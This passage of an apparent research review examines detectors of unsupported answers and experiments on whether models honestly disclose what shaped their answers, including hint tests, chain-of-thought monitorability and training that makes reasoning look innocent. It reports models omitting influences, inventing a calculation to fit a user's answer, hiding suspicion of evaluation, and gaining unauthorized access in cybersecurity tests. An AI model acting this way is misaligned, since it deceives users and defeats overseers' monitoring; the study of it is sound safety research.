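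ReDeEP warns when the memory score is high and the context score is low. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked unsupported text, its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across three Llama models. In one of these models, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores for supported answers than for unsupported ones.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, dispute the idea that heavy use of memory is a warning sign. They examined citations in long reports by two Llama models, using a larger model to judge whether each cited document supported the text. Their best detector reached an AUROC of 0.74. The MLP layers changed the residual stream more for correct citations than for incorrect ones, which they interpret as the model's memory confirming what it had read. But a model that remembered a fact and then found a passage to match could produce the same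 pattern. MLP layers also do more than recall facts, so the size of their output is only a rough measure of how much the model used its memory.

The labels in both studies record whether a source supports the text, not whether the model used it. A detector trained on them would therefore learn to accept "1889" even if the model recalled it from memory, as long as the cited source supports it.

More recent detectors make this limitation easier to see, because they don't look inside the model that wrote the answer. A second model reads the passages, the question and the finished answer, and a classifier uses that model's internal states to predict whether the passages support the answer. *InterpDetect* (2025) used a 0.6-billion-parameter model to check answers by GPT-4.1 mini in this way. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*,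 report AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84 on RAGTruth with seven reader models, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP. This comparison somewhat overstates their method's advantage, because those ReDeEP figures are for answers by Llama-2-7B, and ReDeEP reached 0.82 on answers by Llama-2-13B.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) did better still in *Grounding Probes* by training a linear classifier on a reader model's middle-layer states, averaged over the answer. Its AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.89 with four different readers. Asking the same readers directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73, so their internal states held information that their replies didn't convey.

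A reader model has access only to the text, so it can't determine whether the original model copied "1889" from the source or recalled it from training. Reader models match or beat ReDeEP on RAGTruth, so a high score on that benchmark isn't evidence that a detector measures whether the model used its source. A detector meant to measure this should be tested on answers whose origin is known, and it should outperform a reader model given the same text.

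## Claims that a model is honest about its reasons

To show that a model is honest about its reasons, an overseer has to find out what produced the answer and compare that with the reasons the model gives. Showing that the answer is grounded requires only the first step. A model can give its reasons in a citation, in an explanation to the user, or in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

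Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and adds, "I think it was 1887." The model would otherwise have answered "1889", but it now answers "1887" and explains that engineers finished the tower that year. The suggestion changed the answer, and the explanation doesn't mention it. To conclude that the model was dishonest, we need four premises:

1. The suggestion affected the answer.
2. The model left this out of its account, or denied it.
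3. The model had access to the fact that the suggestion had affected its answer.
4. Someone had asked the model for its reasons, or could reasonably expect it to give them.

If the model has no way of knowing what changed its answer, its explanation is mistaken rather than deceptive. If nobody wanted its reasons, leaving one out isn't dishonest. Many people would call a model dishonest only if it also meant to mislead, and intent is harder to test than any of the four premises.

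The measures in the earlier sections mostly test whether the suggestion affected the answer. Even a perfect measurement of that effect wouldn't show whether the model could have reported it or whether anyone had asked it to.

### Hint experiments

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that add a hint to a multiple-choice question and check whether the model mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023. They biased prompts by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority or giving example questions whose answers followed a positional pattern. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these biases shifted the models' answers, but their explanations never mentioned the biases.

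In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions with and without a hint. Some hints attributed an answer to a Stanford professor or put it in apparent metadata for the question. Others included the answer with a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For the more troubling hints, such as unauthorized access, the rates were 41% and 19%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

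One objection is that following a hint such as "the answer is C" takes so little work that a model can do it without writing down any step that depends on the hint. On a harder task, it might have to write out the steps that matter. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions didn't require written reasoning and that monitoring might be easier on harder tasks. This limits what the experiment shows about monitoring a long and complicated plan, but the models' explanations still usually left out something that had changed their answers.

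Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found much higher disclosure rates, from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints in 74.8% of cases, almost twice the rate Anthropic had found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure explain the difference.

The definition matters. Young scored the same reasoning in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, keyword rules accepted any clear mention of the hint, and three other models judged the remaining cases.

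| Hint | Disclosed, by Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, by keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata contains it | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. A model could write "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then argue for C. This would count as disclosure under the keyword rules, but might not for a judge checking whether the model said it relied on the hint. The stricter standard seems right for an honesty claim, because the model has mentioned the hint without saying that it changed the answer.

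These experiments also have to establish that the hint affected the answer. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, and counted a hint as influential if the answer moved to the hinted option. The claim about an earlier choice counted as influential in 650 of 5,976 runs, or 10.9%. Suppose that adding any sentence changes 9% of answers and that these changes fall evenly on the three other options. Then about 3% of answers would move to the hinted option by chance, accounting for more than a quarter of the 650 cases. The model would have no influence to disclose in those cases. If it mentioned the hint in none of them, its disclosure rate in the others would be about 49% instead of 35.5%. Paraphrase controls and repeated runs would reduce this error. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a filter that makes such estimates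 less sensitive to cases where noise dominates.

Young found that models' reasoning contained words referring to the hint in about 87.5% of influenced cases, but their final answers did so in 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets this as models recognizing the hint's influence and suppressing any mention of it in their answers. But the prompt told them to "select exactly one answer" and didn't ask for an explanation, so a short reply that names an option without mentioning the professor isn't evidence of concealment. To test for concealment, Young would have had to ask the models what had influenced them.

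### Incomplete and false accounts

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint does not prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. Every explanation leaves something out, so what an account includes may be accurate even if it doesn't mention the hint.

To test this, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many responses to each hinted question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples would mention the hint. With the professor hint, the chance was close to 0.9 for a small Gemma model at $k = 16$. For two small Llama models it stayed below 0.5, and with metadata hints it hardly rose for any of the three. They interpret the steady rise as a sign that the accounts are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

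However, the chance of at least one success can't fall as the number of attempts grows. A model that mentioned the hint in 13% of responses, independently each time, would reach $1 - 0.87^{16} = 0.89$ after sixteen attempts. It would still omit the hint from 87% of its responses, and a user normally reads only one. The curves for metadata hints are flat, as we would expect if models almost never mention those hints. The judge that detected mentions had a precision of 36%, so nearly two thirds of the mentions it reported were false, and these false mentions also accumulate over repeated samples.

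Their mediation analysis is better evidence. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. Let $x$ be the original prompt, $c$ the reasoning the model wrote for it, and $x_h$ and $c_h$ the versions with the hint. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the average effects are

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big].$$

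Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.05 with neither change, 0.30 when we add only the hint, and 0.45 when we swap in only the reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.25 and the indirect effect 0.40.

Zaman and Srivastava used reasoning that didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. With metadata hints, the direct effect was usually larger. The written reasoning therefore often influenced the answer. But reasoning can name the chosen option, and some of the indirect effect may come from the model repeating that option as its answer.

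Reasoning can also influence an answer while misrepresenting how the model reached it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced such a case with an attribution graph, a map of how internal features influence one another on a single prompt, computed from a simplified stand-in for the model. A user asked Claude for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and said that they had got 4. Claude couldn't work out the cosine, but wrote that it was about 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4. The graph showed that Claude had worked backwards from the user's 4 to get 0.8.

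A mediation test would probably find a large indirect effect here, because anyone who reads "0.8" and multiplies by 5 gets 4. The account is still false, not just incomplete, because Claude chose 0.8 to fit the answer and presented it as the result of a calculation. To detect this, an investigator has to find out where the 0.8 came from, either by tracing it inside the model or by changing the user's number and checking whether the supposed cosine changes too. Neither method would show that Claude could have reported what it was doing.

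### Comparing stated and measured influences

A hint experiment tests one factor added to the prompt. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares how much many concepts already in a question influence the model's answer with how often its explanations cite them as influences.

In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it preferred the older applicant, now a woman, in 70% of trials, up from 26%. Rewording usually causes a much smaller shift. GPT-3.5's explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

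Their full method has four steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages, and plausible alternative values for each.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed at a time.
3. The model under test answers each version several times. A concept's causal effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the changed and original questions.
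4. The second model reads the explanations and records how often they imply that each concept mattered.

The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the concepts' causal effects and how often the explanations cite them as influences. To reduce sampling noise, Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to the whole dataset, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

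Suppose traits, age and gender had effects of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.40 in the nursing example, and the explanations credited them 85%, 62% and 0% of the time. The correlation would be −0.92, which correctly indicates that the explanations emphasize the wrong concepts. But if the explanations credited them 10%, 5% and 40% of the time, the correlation would be 1, even though 60% of the explanations would omit gender, the most influential concept. The score measures whether explanations weigh influences correctly relative to one another, so an overseer who wants to know how often a model discloses a particular influence needs the rate itself.

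Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about social bias, the models' explanations hid the influence of bias and, unexpectedly, of safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. The method is especially useful here because it detects when an explanation credits evidence that had no effect, as well as when it leaves out evidence that did. Zhou and colleagues found both errors in GPT-5 mini, which often credited suggestions that had made no difference.

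### Whether a model can know what moved it

None of these experiments tests whether the model had access to the causes of its answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training models to predict the results of interventions.

In one task, Qwen3-8B completed sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers patched in activations from a sentence about another city. An explainer model received the sentence, the place of the patch and the patched vector, and had to predict whether the completion would change and to what. In a second task, the explainer read a multiple-choice question with a hint and predicted what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint. The explainers were a copy of Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of about the same size. These are the percentages of predictions that were right in full:

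| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Self-explanation also outperformed explanation by other models when Llama was the target. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can explain it.

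The advantage may have a less interesting explanation in each task. When the explainer receives the patched vector as part of its input, a copy of Qwen may do better because it represents information in the same format as the original. In a related experiment, Llama-3-8B described the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did, which suggests that being a similar model matters more than being the same one. In the hint task, a copy of Qwen could predict what the original would answer without the hint by working out its own answer, which requires knowledge of its own behaviour but not of the mechanism behind it.

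A claim about honesty, though, may require only that the model knows how it behaves. If a model can tell that it would have answered "1889" without the user's suggestion, it knows what it ought to report, however it found out. The untrained model showed little sign of this knowledge. In only 8.6% of examples, it predicted that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had balanced the examples so that about half would change. An untrained model's failure to mention a hint is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, because the model may not know that the hint mattered. The same omission would be more suspicious after successful training.

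Reading a model's internal states can give a different kind of evidence about access. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this, and the researchers corroborated these findings with other methods. Like a probe's accuracy, this shows that the information was present, but not that it changed what Claude did or that Claude could have reported it if asked.

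### Why developers want other evidence

Written reasoning is still useful despite its omissions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. A monitor doesn't need a complete account of why a model acted if the reasoning contains enough to reveal the misbehaviour.

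In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that monitoring would become harder as models grew more intelligent. The prediction rests on two proxies, which OpenAI calls imperfect. The first is how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, which improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text and with some architecture changes. The second is how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control.

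The first trend gives us less reason to expect that harder tasks will force models to write out their reasons. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that as models get better at predicting text, they can consistently do more without writing their reasoning down. A newer model may therefore not need written steps for a task that required them from its predecessor.

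In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives the same concern as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to work on monitoring internal activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on identifying which contextual factors drove a model's decisions.

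Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation without internet access. Claude's reasoning might mention the simulation whether or not that statement led to the intrusions. Rerunning the evaluations in a sealed environment without the statement would test its effect, and the results could then be compared with Claude's original reasoning. If Claude behaved the same way without the statement, any explanation that blamed the simulation would be doubtful.

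### Training against the measure

Developers who can measure disclosure will be tempted to train on it, but even training that doesn't reward disclosure can affect it. Anthropic rewarded Claude for correct answers to hard maths and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its reasoning and so reveal more. Disclosure of hints rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose them in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer instead.

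Rewarding or penalizing the reasoning itself carries a more direct risk. If training punishes whatever a monitor flags in the reasoning, a model can improve its score by behaving well or by writing reasoning that looks more innocent. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore urge developers to consider how their training decisions affect monitoring. OpenAI aims not to grade reasoning during reinforcement learning, but found that it had accidentally done so for several released models. It saw no clear loss of monitorability. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judges that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

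In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose improving reasoning without training against a monitor, by rewarding it for being informative about the model's output, in the sense of mutual information. This improved monitoring of three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case through training against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with ordinary reasoning. But reasoning can be informative about an output without giving its true cause, as when Claude's invented cosine of 0.8 perfectly predicts the answer 4. The method may therefore make models easier to monitor without making them more honest about their reasons.

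Rewarding models for mentioning hints has a different weakness, because a model could learn to say that every hint it sees influenced its answer. The disclosure rate would reach 100%, and users could no longer tell from a disclosure whether a hint had mattered. It would be better to reward models for stating effects that match the measured ones, and to include hints that made no difference. A model could then improve by disclosing a hint's influence or by no longer being influenced, and either would be desirable. But it could also learn to do this only for hints like those in training, a concern that Zaman and Srivastava raise about an existing method for training models to verbalize reward hacking.

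Internal measures may be at least as vulnerable. If a developer penalized a model whenever certain attention heads carried a user's suggestion, training could move the suggestion to other heads and leave its effect on the answer intact. Rerunning the model without the suggestion would still reveal that effect, wherever the model carried it. This makes input edits a better final check, especially if the developer keeps the edited factors out of training. Li and colleagues likewise say that when the stakes are high, people must check models' trained self-descriptions against more rigorous techniques, such as explicit counterfactual experiments.

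Input edits can also fail if the model recognizes them as a test. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected an evaluation without saying so. A model that does this could disclose planted hints while concealing the influences that matter in ordinary use. Evaluators can reduce this risk by editing real conversations instead of exam questions, and by checking the model's internal states for signs that it suspects a test.
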